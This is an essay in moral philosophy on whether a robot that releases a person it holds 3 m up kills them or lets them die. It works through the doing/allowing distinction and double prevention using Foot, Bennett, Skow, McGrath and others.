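# Does a robot that lets go of a person it is holding kill them or let them die?

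## The case, its variants and the distinctions it turns on

A robot is holding a person 3 m above a hard floor. Its grip opens, and the person falls, hits the floor at roughly 28 km/h and dies. The robot could be described as killing the person or as letting them die. Moral philosophers treat these as rival descriptions, and their debate in its present form goes back to Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The debate developed around cases with human agents, such as a driver who steers a runaway tram, a doctor who switches off a respirator, and a firefighter who moves a safety net from under one falling person to catch two others. The robot's case resembles those of the respirator and the net, except that the support is part of the agent's own body.

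Hospitals already use machines that bear a patient's weight, though near the height of a bed. The ALTA Platform, in use in 2026, rolls under a patient and moves them sideways onto a stretcher or an imaging table (University of Ottawa, *Robotic Platform Eases Patient Transfers at Bruyère Health*). A single member of staff can run it, and its first hospital in the United States is Lahey Hospital & Medical Centre (MedTech Spectrum, *Able Innovations Deploys Robotic Patient Delivery Platform in the U.S*). It carries people from below and has no grip to open. Powered lifters are closer to the case. PTR Robots makes a mobile lifter that can help a patient stand up after an operation on a broken hip (Hospital + Healthcare, *Mobile lifting robot transfers and rehabilitates patients*). ROBEAR, a research prototype from 2015, could lift a patient from a bed into a wheelchair (*Engineering a robot that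 assists in direct nursing care*). The 3 m drop in the case is an idealisation that makes the fall deadly. A drop from bed height that broke a hip would raise the same question about harm rather than death.

The answer may depend on how the person came to be held above the ground and on how the grip works, so the case has several versions. In the Lifted case, the robot raised the person from safe ground. In the Caught case, the person was already falling, perhaps from a roof, when the robot caught them. In both cases the robot may have a powered grip, which stays closed only while its motor has current, or a locking grip, which stays closed without power until a motor command opens it. In these four versions, the robot's own controller causes the release, meaning the opening of the grip by any mechanism. In the Outsider case, someone with no authority over the robot, such as a stranger with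 a stolen password, makes the grip open. In every version the robot could have gone on holding, nobody else can break the fall, and the person has not asked to be dropped.

The case is hard because it shares a feature with each of the two standard patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a standard case of doing harm as one in which the agent sets in motion a physical force that reaches the victim, as when Bob pushes a boulder that rolls downhill and crushes Victor. In a standard case of allowing harm, the boulder is already rolling and the agent does not step in. A robot that opens its locking grip acts, but it does not push the person down. Gravity was already pulling on them, and the release only removes what was holding them up.

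Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, distinguishes the two patterns with three cases of a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In the first, John pushes the vehicle and starts it rolling. In the second, it is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and John kicks the rock away. In the third, it is rolling, a rock lies near its path, and John does not put the rock in the way. Bennett wants to separate what happens because a person did something from what happens because he did not, so he groups kicking the rock away with pushing the vehicle. But most people, he reports, would say that John "lets" the vehicle go over both when he kicks the rock away and when he leaves the other rock where it is.

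The robot's grip, like the rock, is usually called a barrier, meaning something that keeps a harmful process from reaching its victim. The comparison fits the Caught case better than the Lifted case, because in the Lifted case nobody was falling before the robot acted. Philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier counts as doing harm, allowing harm, or neither.

### Doing harm and acting

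An agent does harm if it brings the harm about, and allows harm if it could have prevented the harm but didn't. When the harm is a death, doing it is killing and allowing it is letting die. Whether the agent acted is a separate question, which depends only on whether it moved or issued a command, rather than staying still or stopping what it was doing. A robot with a locking grip has to act to release a person, while one with a powered grip can release them by ceasing to power it, though the person falls in both cases.

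The phrase "lets go" can mislead, because it seems to settle the question in favour of letting die. Foot distinguished two senses of "allowing". One is forbearing to prevent, where a train of events is already under way and the agent could intervene but does not. The other is removing an obstacle, as when someone pulls out a plug and allows the water to flow. Letting go of a person is at best "letting" in the second sense, and much of the dispute is about whether that counts as letting die.

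A person can do harm, rather than merely allow it, by failing to act. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the main attempts to distinguish doing from allowing, lists equating doing with acting and allowing with failing to act as one of two mistaken assumptions that have made the analysis harder than it need be. Foot had already given the standard counterexample. An actor who does not turn up for a performance generally spoils it, and we would not say that he allowed it to be spoiled. In another example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Bennett's later work, a man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. Any movement of his would let her breathe, but he keeps perfectly still. She suffocates, and intuitively he has killed her.

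The opposite mismatch is allowing a death through an action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a would-be donor lets a starving child die by telephoning an attorney to cancel a direct debit. Telephoning is clearly an action, but the donor appears only to have declined to help, and it seems odd that making a call should turn that into a killing.

This second example is less secure than the first. It is based on a story of Bennett's in which he has given his accountant full power of attorney and learns that, through a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away 10% of his income to pay for a village's well. He rings the accountant and stops it. Bennett himself does not count the call as allowing. Very few of the ways he could have moved his body at that moment would have stopped the accountant, and he chose one of them, so on his account the village declines because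 of something he did. He grants that it is also natural to sort his options by what becomes of the money (bonds, a swimming pool, the village), in which case ringing the accountant and never sending a cheque both count as not giving the money to the village. But he can find no rule for sorting options this way that does not rely on prior moral judgements.

The donor is a closer comparison for the robot than the actor is, because the donor and the robot both end support by doing something. If the donor's telephone call counts as letting die, then the robot's release is not a killing merely because it takes a motor command. If Bennett has classified the call correctly, the example does not support that conclusion. But he thinks stopping the accountant is morally no different from never sending the money.

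### What the classification leaves open

Whether a death was a killing is easy to confuse with other questions about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four: whether the agent intended the death, whether the agent could easily have prevented it, whether it was certain to follow from the agent's conduct, and whether that conduct was wrong.

A driver who fatally hits someone without noticing has killed without intending to, while a relative who lets a child drown for the sake of an inheritance intends the death but doesn't kill. Whether the robot's software contains a plan to kill therefore doesn't settle whether releasing the person kills them or lets them die, since a fault in the gripper's code could send the motor the same command as a programmer's deliberate instruction to kill.

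The certainty of death also doesn't distinguish killing from letting die. A poisoner who adds small doses to someone's meals may leave them a 20% chance of survival, but if they die, she has killed them. The only person who can water a plant can guarantee its death by not watering it, and that is still letting it die. People can survive a 3 m fall, but this doesn't make a fatal one a case of letting die.

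Ease is a little more misleading, because killing is usually easier to avoid than letting die. But saving someone by throwing a life preserver takes no effort, and some killings are hard to avoid. In the encyclopedia's example, the brakes of a light vehicle have failed, and its occupant has to hold tight to a tree to keep the vehicle from hitting a pedestrian. A robot on mains power can keep holding 70 kg with little difficulty, while one with a nearly flat battery cannot do so for long. That difference affects how much one may ask of the robot, but it does not by itself turn a killing into a letting die.

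Two examples count against making wrongness part of the definition of "killing". Parents who do not feed their children let them die, which is appalling, and people who kill in self-defence do something most of us accept. Defining "killing" as "wrongly bringing about a death" would also make our reasoning circular. To decide whether the robot may open its grip, we would ask whether that would be a killing, but to answer we would first have to know whether the robot may open its grip. The claim that killing is worse than letting die would also become true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it.

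In ordinary language, whether we say that someone killed can depend on a moral judgment about what they did. Bennett gives the example of a houseplant that dies of drought. He observes that whether we say a man killed it depends largely on whether it was his job to water it, which is a moral consideration. He therefore demands a distinction whose terms have no moral content, so that any moral importance it has can be established afterwards. McMahan, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, also looks for "empirical criteria" for the two concepts, specifically where someone withdraws aid or protection. It is easy to let a moral judgment in when describing the robot too. Because the robot is meant to hold people, we may feel that it had a duty to hold on, and so say that it killed the person. The duty may be an excellent reason to condemn the release, but it doesn't establish whether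 the release was a killing or a letting die.

### Why it matters which it was

Most people think that killing needs a stronger justification than letting die. Philosophers call the general form of this view the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, and some of them reject it.

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, gives the best-known argument that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference. He describes two men, Smith and Jones, who each stand to inherit if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith sneaks into the bathroom and drowns the boy in his bath. Jones sneaks in meaning to do the same, but as he enters, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without his help. Rachels designed the cases to differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets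 die. He thinks it obvious that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and that it would be no defence at all for Jones to say he had only let the boy die.

The verdict on Jones is hard to resist, but the conclusion does not follow from it, as Quinn (1989) explains in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*. Quinn's thesis concerns how much it takes to justify a harm, not how bad an unjustified harm is. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, your right that the police stay out of your home is easier to override than your right that ordinary citizens stay out, since the police can more readily have a good enough reason to enter. Yet when the police break in without such a reason, it is no less bad than when a citizen does, and if anything worse. Blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on the strength of the right. Smith and Jones both act for money,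 which justifies neither of them, so a pair of cases like theirs cannot show whether one needed more justification than the other.

The encyclopedia also reports Scott Hill's objection that the two cases don't match, because Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith had no chance merely to let the boy die. Shelly Kagan objects to generalizing from one pair of cases to all pairs, since a factor may make no difference in one setting and a great deal in another. Quinn's reply seems the most useful of the three here because it suggests looking for a difference in cases where the agent has a respectable reason for what happens.

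*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* opens with such a case. A mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops for him, the two will die. It seems at least permissible to drive on. Now suppose that the boulder is blocking her road, and that she can get through in time only by pushing it onto the trapped man. That seems impermissible, although the same number of people would die and her aim is just as good. These cases show what a defender of the doctrine is defending, which the bathtub case does not. They don't prove the doctrine, since someone who shares Rachels's view can reject the intuition about pushing the boulder.

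If a robot drops someone for no reason, the release is indefensible whether it counts as killing or letting die, so this case doesn't reveal a practical difference between the two. Suppose instead that two other people are about to fall, and the robot can catch them only with the arm that is holding the first person. If letting go is letting die, saving the two may well justify it, just as saving more people justifies the rescuer in driving on. If letting go is killing, the doctrine implies that saving the two probably doesn't justify it.

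## Whether the release causes the death or only gravity does

Suppose the robot has a locking grip, which opens only on a motor command. Someone might argue that gravity killed the person and that the robot only stopped resisting gravity. On this view, a cause must pass on force or energy to whatever it affects, and opening a grip passes on neither to the person it holds. The release would then not be a cause of the death, so if killing someone requires causing their death, the robot would not have killed the person.

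The fact that gravity does the damage is not enough to show that the release doesn't cause the death. Gravity also does the damage when one person pushes another off a cliff, and nobody doubts that the push causes the death. Suppose a shove sends a 70 kg person over a 3 m edge at 1 m/s. The shove gives them 35 J of energy and gravity adds about 2,060 J during the fall, so the shove supplies less than 2% of their energy at impact. A defender of the robot has to say that the push is a cause because it adds this small amount of energy, and that the release is not a cause because it adds none.

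### Where the energy comes from

A 70 kg person weighs 70 × 9.81 ≈ 687 N, and the robot's grip has to push up with the same force to hold them still. Ignoring air resistance, once the grip opens they fall 3 m in √(2 × 3 / 9.81) ≈ 0.78 s and reach a speed of √(2 × 9.81 × 3) ≈ 7.7 m/s. Their energy on impact is 687 × 3 ≈ 2,060 J. The motor that opens the grip also uses energy, but this moves the fingers, and none of it reaches the person apart from a trace transferred by friction.

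The claim about energy is true, but the claim about force is only half true. The release adds no force, but it removes the robot's upward force, and the net force on the person goes from zero to 687 N downwards. Gravity was pulling just as hard a minute earlier, when the person was safe, so it can't explain by itself why they fell when they did.

The source of the 2,060 J differs between the Lifted and Caught cases. In the Lifted case, the robot's motors did 2,060 J of work in raising the person 3 m, and the fall turns that stored energy into motion. In the Caught case, the energy came from whatever got the person onto the roof, perhaps their own legs as they climbed the stairs, and the robot removed energy by catching them. If they had already fallen 3 m, it had to absorb about 2,060 J just to cancel the speed they had gained.

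If causing means passing on energy, the robot causes the death in the Lifted case by lifting the person, not by letting go. In the Caught case, the victim's own climb up the stairs causes the death, and the robot does not. These verdicts are hard to accept. The lift would count as a cause even if it was careful and helpful, and even in the Outsider case, where a stranger makes the grip open. The release, which the person would have begged the robot not to make, would not count as a cause in any of these cases. One could reply that an agent can be responsible for a death it did not cause, since a theory of causation is not a theory of blame. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it can no longer excuse the robot by saying that only gravity caused the death.

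The premise that causes pass on force or energy also fails in everyday cases. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, gives the example of turning off the heating, which causes her house to cool without pushing anything. Turning it off supplies no energy to the cooling, because heat was already escaping through the walls and the heating had been replacing it.

### Preventing a prevention

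Turning off the heating and opening a grip are both examples of what philosophers call double prevention, in which one event prevents another that would have prevented an outcome. They disagree about whether double prevention is a kind of causation, partly because different examples support different answers.

Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* describes a bomber pilot flying to a target with a fighter escort. The escort shoots down an enemy plane that would otherwise have shot down the bomber and prevented the bombing. The fight takes place hundreds of miles from the bomber, and the bomber's pilot never knows about it. We might well give the escort some credit for the mission. But it also seems natural to say that the fight had no causal connection with the bombing, since nothing physical passed between the two events.

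Guns suggest the opposite answer. In the design that philosophers usually discuss, a catch called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way, the spring drives a striker into the cartridge, and the powder explodes. Pulling the trigger obviously causes the gun to fire, even though the trigger doesn't push the spring or the bullet. Schaffer (2000), in *Causation by Disconnection*, argues that some causes have no physical connection to their effects, and the gun is one of his examples.

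Given Schaffer's example, anyone who defends the robot by appealing to gravity must either accept that a release can be a cause, in which case the defence fails, or deny that pulling a trigger causes a gun to fire. *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow 2023) lists two more of Schaffer's examples. The heart keeps the brain from dying of lack of oxygen, and a bullet in the heart kills by stopping it from doing so. A muscle fibre contracts when calcium stops a protein, tropomyosin, from preventing the contraction. A shooting therefore includes a release in the shooter's finger, one in the gun and one in the victim's chest. The muscle example also undermines the contrast with pushing someone off a cliff, because people push with their muscles. If no release were a cause, the nerve signal that starts a push would not cause the arm to move.

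The gun also helps show whether it matters where the energy came from. *Absence and Abnormality* uses the single-action revolver as its leading example of double prevention. The shooter cocks the hammer by drawing it back against a spring, and the sear holds it there until someone pulls the trigger. Cocking the hammer stores energy in the spring, much as the robot stores energy by lifting the person. If one person cocks the revolver and another pulls the trigger, the energy that drives the hammer came from the first person, but the second still caused the gun to fire. By the same reasoning, the robot's release can cause the fall in both the Lifted case, where the robot supplied the energy, and the Caught case, where it did not.

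Hall responds to double prevention by arguing that the word "cause" covers two relations. The first is dependence, in which one event would not have happened without another, and the second is production, in which one event helps to bring about another. The death depends on the release, since the person would not have fallen if the grip had stayed shut, so the release is a cause in at least one of Hall's senses. Mumford and Anjum (2009), in *Double Prevention and Powers*, observe that anyone who analyses causation as this kind of dependence has to count double prevention as causation.

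But dependence alone shows little. Hall's typing depended on no meteorite hitting his house a moment earlier and on the President not walking in to interrupt him, but he doesn't want to count these among its causes. A defender of the robot could concede that the death depended on the release and still deny that the release brought it about in the way a push would have.

### Interrupting a prevention and blocking one

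Skow argues that double prevention is sometimes causation and sometimes not, depending on whether the prevention had already begun. In interrupting double prevention, something is already holding a process back, and the agent stops it from continuing to do so. In blocking double prevention, the agent stops something before it has begun to hold the process back. Skow counts interrupting as causing but not blocking. When someone pulls the trigger, the sear may have been restraining the spring for an hour. The enemy pilot, by contrast, was not yet preventing the bombing when he was out of the fight. (Skow uses a version of Hall's story in which a malfunction makes the enemy plane explode.)

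An agent can interrupt some activity without interrupting a prevention. In a real legal case that Skow discusses, Judge Tally learned that the Skelton brothers were riding to another town to kill a man called Ross, and that someone had sent Ross a warning by telegram. Tally telegraphed the operator in that town not to deliver it, and the Skeltons killed Ross. The warning was already on its way but had not yet held the Skeltons back, so Skow classes Tally's telegram as blocking.

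Skow admits that ordinary speech blurs the distinction. Someone driving to the shop for eggs may say they are making an omelette, and in that loose sense a pilot who is still miles away may already be "preventing" a bombing. Skow needs the stricter sense, in which the prevention has really started, and he accepts that some cases will be borderline.

When the motor command to let go arrives, the robot's grip is pushing up on the person with 687 N, and it has been holding them since it lifted or caught them. The release therefore ends what was preventing the fall, and on Skow's view it causes the fall. In one of his examples, two pillars lean against each other and hold each other up, and you push one away so that the other falls. Your push caused the second pillar to fall, even though you never touched it and gravity brought it down.

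Another of Skow's examples is closer to the Caught case. Suzy drops a branch above a bottle, and Billy runs and catches the branch. A ball then hits him and he drops the branch, which breaks the bottle. Skow counts this as interrupting double prevention, even though the branch was falling before Billy touched it. Billy lets go because a ball hits him, whereas the robot's own controller opens its grip. That difference does not seem to affect whether the release is a cause, because the motor command is still distinct from the grip and stops it from holding.

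Skow's distinction has an awkward consequence for a robot that catches people. Suppose its arm is swinging out towards a falling person and the controller calls it back just before it touches them. The command blocks a prevention, so Skow would say that it does not cause the death. If the arm instead holds the person for a tenth of a second before letting go, he would say that the command to let go does cause the death. It may seem arbitrary that a tenth of a second makes this difference. Skow could reply that in the second case the person stopped falling, so the opening of the grip explains why they started to fall again. This is a reasonable answer about causation, but it gives us little reason to think that one command is morally much worse than the other.

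Skow also considers a rival explanation of why some double preventions seem to be causes. James Woodward suggests that we judge them to be causes when the dependence is stable, meaning that it would survive a wide range of changes in the circumstances. To test this, Skow imagines that Suzy shoves one of the leaning pillars, and that if she hadn't, someone else would have shoved it had the temperature been very slightly different. The dependence of the fall on Suzy's shove is now fragile, but her shove still seems to cause it. Likewise, a robot's release still seems to cause the person's fall even if, had the robot held on, a faulty backup circuit would have opened the grip on a slightly colder day.

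Sorting examples by intuition is still fairly weak evidence, as Bennett's example of a forest fire shows. Heavy rain falls in April, there are electrical storms in May and June, and in June lightning starts a fire. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May. Bennett finds it unacceptable to say that the rain caused the June fire, and Skow agrees, because the rain blocked a prevention that had not begun. Hall warns against treating such reactions as final. He argues that the presence of an unburnt forest in June is one of the causes of the fire, and that the rain is part of the reason the forest was still there. Hall also ends up denying that the rain produced the fire, but he thinks that denying it requires an argument about what causation is like.

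### Locality, transitivity and omissions

Some philosophers have argued that double prevention cannot be causation because it violates general principles that causation obeys. Skow replies that these arguments succeed against blocking but not against interrupting.

One of the principles, locality, requires a cause to be next to its effect or linked to it by a chain of intermediate causes, each next to the one after it. No such chain links the fight in the sky with the bombing hundreds of miles away. Hall argues that if the fight were a cause of the bombing, this would be action at a distance, and even the ordinary laws of colliding balls would permit such action, since one collision can prevent a second that would have prevented a third. In a gun, by contrast, the trigger acts on the sear, which touches the spring. Similarly, the robot's motor moves its fingers, the fingers are touching the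 person, and the fall begins where the fingers were. Skow calls his general argument that interrupting is local "hand-wavy", but for the grip we can check each link directly.

This also resolves an apparent conflict between Skow and Schaffer. Skow finds an unbroken chain of events in the gun, while Schaffer says that causes like this have no physical connection with their effects. Each event in the chain can be adjacent to the next even though no energy passes from the trigger to the spring. Someone who argues from gravity looks only for a transfer of energy and so misses the chain.

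Hall also argues that whether one event causes another should depend on the process that links them, not on facts elsewhere. Suppose the enemy pilot's home base was going to call him back rather than order an attack. The fight and the bomber's flight could then be exactly the same, but shooting him down would have made no difference to the bombing. So if the fight is a cause, that is only because of somebody's intentions at a distant base. Whether the robot's release causes the death doesn't depend on anything like that. If something else had also been holding the person up, they wouldn't have fallen, but that difference would be visible at the scene.

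Transitivity is the principle that if one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. Suppose Billy runs to catch the branch but trips and never reaches it. His running causes him to trip. If his tripping causes the bottle to break, then by transitivity his running to save the bottle helps to break it. Hall finds this kind of conclusion silly, and Skow agrees that the tripping is not a cause. The tripping is a case of blocking, because Billy had not begun to protect the bottle.

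Skow then tries to create the same problem with an interruption. As Billy runs, he kicks a ball that bounces off a tree. Once he has caught the branch, the returning ball knocks it out of his hands. Here Skow thinks Billy's running is a cause of the bottle's breaking, so the case is not a counterexample to transitivity.

This is the least convincing step in Skow's argument, because he only asserts that the running is a cause. The bottle would have broken if Billy had stayed at home, just as in the version where he trips. In the Caught case, the robot could not have dropped the person without catching them, so the catch would be one of the causes of the death. Calling the catch a cause sounds unfair, but it is easier to accept if it means only that the catch helps to explain why the person fell from the robot's grip, at that time and from that height. A critic who still rejects it could say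 that interruptions also threaten transitivity, which would weaken Skow's claim to have found the right dividing line. The Lifted case does not have this problem, because the person would have been standing on the floor without the lift, and it isn't strange to list the lift among the causes of a fall from 3 m.

Some philosophers deny that double prevention is causation because it always involves an omission, such as the enemy pilot's not shooting, and they hold that an omission cannot be a cause or an effect. Skow replies that stopping pushing on a spring is different from failing to push on it, because stopping is a change and requires having pushed before. When the robot lets go, its grip changes from pushing up with 687 N to not pushing at all.

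A referee of Skow's paper objected that if the trigger causes the sear to change from pushing to not pushing, it also causes the sear not to push, which is an omission. The same objection would apply to the robot's grip. Skow sees no reason to accept the referee's inference when the resulting state is an omission, and he doubts it even in ordinary cases. Rain causes the ground to become wet, but he thinks that being wet is a state rather than an event, and that only events can be caused. This defence relies on a disputed theory of events, which isn't needed for the simpler point that the grip was pushing and then stopped.

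### Causing a death without killing

According to Skow, the legal philosopher Michael Moore denies in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) that double prevention is ever causation. Moore believes that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but he concedes that shooting someone in the heart looks as bad as stabbing them there. He therefore adds a category of "near-causes", which are not causes but count morally as if they were, and includes some double preventions in it but not others. Skow objects that Moore cannot define the category and does not need it, since the double preventions he wants to include are all interruptions and so are already causes.

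Schaffer (2012), in *Disconnection and Responsibility*, argues that Moore's position commits him to denying that beheading someone causes their death. Moore (2012), in *Four Friendly Critics*, answers that beheadings are causes, although some other double preventions are not. This answer is closer to Skow's view than the position Skow attributes to the book is. Moore decides which double preventions are near-causes by how close the state they bring about is to the harm, or to whatever causes the harm. He has no precise measure of closeness, but takes some comfort in the fact that Thomas Nagel kept using the distinction between intending and foreseeing without having solved a similar problem. The robot's release leaves a person unsupported 3 m above a hard floor, 0.78 s from impact, which seems clearly close. So even if the release were not a cause, Moore would have reason to treat it as one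 morally.

McGrath agrees that the release is a cause of the death, but she thinks an agent can cause a death without making it happen. In one of her examples, a doctor is on his way to restart a woman's heart and will stop only if her husband signs a form refusing resuscitation. The husband signs and the woman dies. His signing was an act and a cause of her death, but he allowed her to die rather than made her die. McGrath thinks the signature lacks the kind of connection to the death that links a push to a fall. An agent makes an outcome happen by causing it through such a connection, and allows it by causing it through an omission or by removing something that would have prevented it.

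Both definitions can apply to the same act. If a man bombs a dam and the flood drowns the villagers below, the bomb is connected to the drownings, but he has also removed a barrier. McGrath concludes that he both made the villagers die and allowed them to die. She supports this with a variant of Foot's plug, in which tiny people live in the drain of a bath and drown when a man lets the water out. He has allowed them to drown, and she can find no relevant difference between the plug and the dam.

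The robot's release fits both of McGrath's definitions. Physical contact connects the opening of the grip with the start of the fall, and the grip was a barrier to the fall. So if killing is making someone die and letting die is allowing it, the robot both killed the person and let them die. But saying that the robot let the person die is not much of a defence, because McGrath thinks that nearly every killing is also a case of allowing death. A bullet stops the breathing that was keeping its victim alive, and shoving someone off a balance beam stops the balancing that was keeping them up.

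McGrath's view is open to challenge where the barrier is part of the agent's body. McMahan describes a Dutch boy who has his finger in a leaking dike and takes it out because he is hungry and tired. The dike breaks and the villagers die. McMahan says that the boy allows them to die, but that if the boy's father had pulled the finger out, the father would have made them die. McGrath replies that the boy and the father each do both, and that any moral difference comes from their motives. She imagines a boy who is well fed and waits until nightfall to take out his finger, so that more people will drown. We are tempted to say that this boy makes them die, although he does physically the same thing as the first boy. The example shows that motive can affect how we describe a case, but not that it makes no difference whose finger was in the dike.

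Skow's account has trouble with the similar case of disconnecting a patient from life support. Doing so interrupts something that was preventing the patient's death, so on his account it causes the death. But many people see disconnecting a patient who cannot recover as letting them die, and think it is easier to justify than poisoning them. Skow suggests borrowing Moore's idea of a "morally appropriate baseline" and comparing the patient's condition with what it would have been without the machines. Some acts that cause death would then be morally equivalent to letting someone die.

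The distinction between causing a death and killing also matters in the Caught case. Skow mentions an example from Samuel Rickless in which someone with a noose around their neck stands on a trapdoor that has begun to break, while a laser holds the door in place. If you turn the laser away, the door finishes breaking and the person falls. Skow thinks turning it away is morally as bad as a standard case of causing harm. Rickless disagrees, because you have only allowed a sequence already under way to continue. In the Caught case, the robot's grip holds a person who was already falling, just as the laser holds a door that was already breaking, so Rickless's reason for judging the act less harshly would apply to the robot too. It would not apply in the Lifted case, where the person was standing safely on the ground until the robot picked them up.

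## Whether it matters how the person came to be at a height

Rickless judges turning the laser away less harshly because the trapdoor had already begun to break. Foot's whole account of killing and letting die, in *Killing and Letting Die*, similarly depends on who started the particular sequence of events that led to the death. A coroner identifies this sequence when reporting what someone died of. Someone who poisons a drink is what Foot calls "the agent" of the drinker's death, while someone who fails to save a person from accident or disease ordinarily is not. She avoids relying on the word "kill" because it doesn't quite fit her distinction. People might call turning off a respirator killing, but she thinks it is morally indistinguishable from allowing someone to die.

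### Starting a fall and letting one continue

In the developed form of her account, Foot distinguishes four ways an agent can be related to a harmful sequence of events. An agent initiates a sequence by starting it, and sustains it by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. Foot counts both as doing harm. The other two are her two senses of "allowing" harm, which are forbearing to prevent a sequence and enabling it by removing an obstacle.

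In her early papers, she asked only who initiated the sequence. Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, gives an example where this question leads to the wrong answer. A rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, with a man trapped in one branch and nobody in the other. Jones reaches through a hole and pushes the rock into the man's branch. Jones didn't start the rock rolling, but he has plainly done more than let the man die.

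In the Caught case, the person was already falling when the robot first touched them. Its grip held back the fall and letting go removed that barrier, so the robot enabled the fall and, on Foot's account, allowed the death. In the Lifted case, the person was standing on the floor, and nothing was under way that would have made them hit it at 7.7 m/s. Foot describes a man trapped on a narrow road, whom rescuers would have to run over to reach five others, as "in no danger unless from us". Similarly, the person in the Lifted case was in danger only from the robot. It lifted them and then opened its grip, so it started the fatal sequence and did the harm.

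Someone might object that the robot in the Caught case sustains the fall, since the fall had stopped and would have stayed stopped but for the release. This objection is hard to answer using Foot's definitions, because an agent who enables a sequence also determines whether it stops or continues. Woollard suggests asking whether the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence. Jones's push is one of the events that carry the rock to its victim. In Bennett's example, someone kicks a rock out of the way of a rolling vehicle, and the kick is not one of the events that carry the vehicle to the cliff. The release resembles the kick, because it doesn't push anyone down. If the robot caught the falling person and then hurled them at the floor, it would be sustaining the fall.

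### The man on the trapdoor

Gallows, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Vihvelin and Tomkow, tests this way of sorting cases. An innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose round his neck. Someone pulls the lever, the trapdoor opens, and the man falls and hangs. It would be absurd to say that the person who pulled the lever merely let him hang, even though they only removed what he was standing on and gravity made him fall.

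The Gallows case is a particular problem for Rickless, who holds that removing a barrier to harm always counts as allowing the harm. He answers that no threatening sequence existed before the lever moved, so whoever pulled it started the sequence and did the harm rather than allowing it.

This answer fits the Lifted case well, because the person is at rest and nothing harmful is happening to them until the robot takes away their support. The robot also has less of an excuse than the person at the lever, who may not have put the man on the gallows.

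The answer fits the Caught case less well. Just before the release, the caught person is in much the same physical state as the man on the trapdoor. Both are at rest, and both will fall if their support is removed. If the man on the trapdoor is not yet under threat, it is hard to see why the caught person is. If gravity is enough to put the caught person under threat, it also threatens the man on the trapdoor and anyone standing on an upstairs floor, and someone who sawed through that floor would only be allowing them to fall.

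### When a fall begins

Quinn raised a similar difficulty for Foot with this example. A man has always lit his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel, though he never promised to. One day he has to rush off to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. Quinn thinks the man clearly allowed this death, but that the neighbour was not in danger beforehand. Rickless thinks it is common sense that the neighbour was in danger. Woollard agrees with Rickless, because the worsening weather, the neighbour's frailty and his inability to light the furnace already added up to a threat, which the man had been holding off.

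Rickless thus finds that the neighbour, who is warm, is under threat, but the man on the trapdoor is not. This may be because the furnace will go out by itself, while the trapdoor will stay shut until someone pulls the lever. But if that were the relevant difference, a person held by a robot with a powered grip would be under threat, like the neighbour. The same person, held at the same height for the same reason by a robot with a locking grip, would not be. Foot would probably reject this, since she thinks a respirator that had to be turned on each morning would raise the same moral problems as existing ones.

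*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* argues that the order of events doesn't determine whether an agent does harm or allows it. A rescuer who drives past a trapped man allows his death whether the boulder is already rolling or starts to roll several hours later. On this reading of Foot, the sequence leading to the harm has to be "appropriately independent" of the agent's behaviour. That can't mean causally independent, because in cases of both doing and allowing, the victim would usually have survived if the agent had behaved differently. The survey concludes that Foot's account is incomplete until someone explains what kind of independence it requires.

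For the robot, a reasonable way to fill the gap is to ask why the person needs the grip. In the Caught case, they need it because of a fall that the robot did not start. In the Lifted case, they need it because the robot took them off the floor. This gives the verdicts that Foot's account seemed to give at first, without having to say whether gravity alone is a threat. It also explains Gallows, provided that whoever pulled the lever, or someone they were working with, put the man on the trapdoor. If a stranger wandered up and pulled the lever, this way of filling the gap would not explain why the stranger did harm, and Rickless's answer would still be needed. (McMahan also treats agents who caused the need for aid as a special case.)

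If the robot lets go a second after the catch, it is clear why the person needed its grip, but the reason becomes less clear as time passes. Suppose the robot catches someone falling from a roof, carries them past a balcony where it could have set them down, and drops them a minute later. At first they needed the grip because they had fallen off the roof, but after the balcony they needed it because the robot had kept them in the air. Nothing in Foot's account seems to determine when the old sequence ends and a new one can begin. Foot allows that there may be "an area of indefiniteness" that reflects our uncertainty about complicated cases.

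Even if the release in the Caught case only enables a fall, it may be harder to justify than never catching the person. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly on the basis of cases in which people reasonably rely on a barrier staying in place. Someone hanging from a gutter, for example, might let go of it because the robot has taken hold of them. If the robot then releases them, it has taken more from them than if it had never reached up, because they gave up their own protection in reliance on its grip.

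### Out of the flood and onto the rocks

A person may be in danger from one thing when the robot picks them up but die from another. Suppose a robot lifts a drowning person out of a flood, swings them over the bank and releases them 3 m above some rocks. As in the Caught case, the person was already in danger of dying when the robot picked them up, but as in the Lifted case, they were not already falling.

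Foot's account counts this as doing harm, because the person dies of injuries from a fall that the robot started. Foot is more lenient about diverting an existing threat. She thinks we may divert a flood towards an area where fewer people would drown, but may not start a flood to put out a fire. The robot started a new threat rather than diverting an existing one, because it took the person out of the water and then exposed them to a fall.

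One might reply that the person was going to die anyway. Woollard discusses an example of Kagan's in which a king stops his queen from choking and at the same moment stabs her in the thigh. Choking would have been far worse than the wound, but he still harmed her, because she had not been under threat of that particular harm. Woollard suggests treating two harms as the same if they make the same facts about the victim true. This test doesn't settle the flood case, because drowning and a broken skull are different facts about a body, but the person is dead either way.

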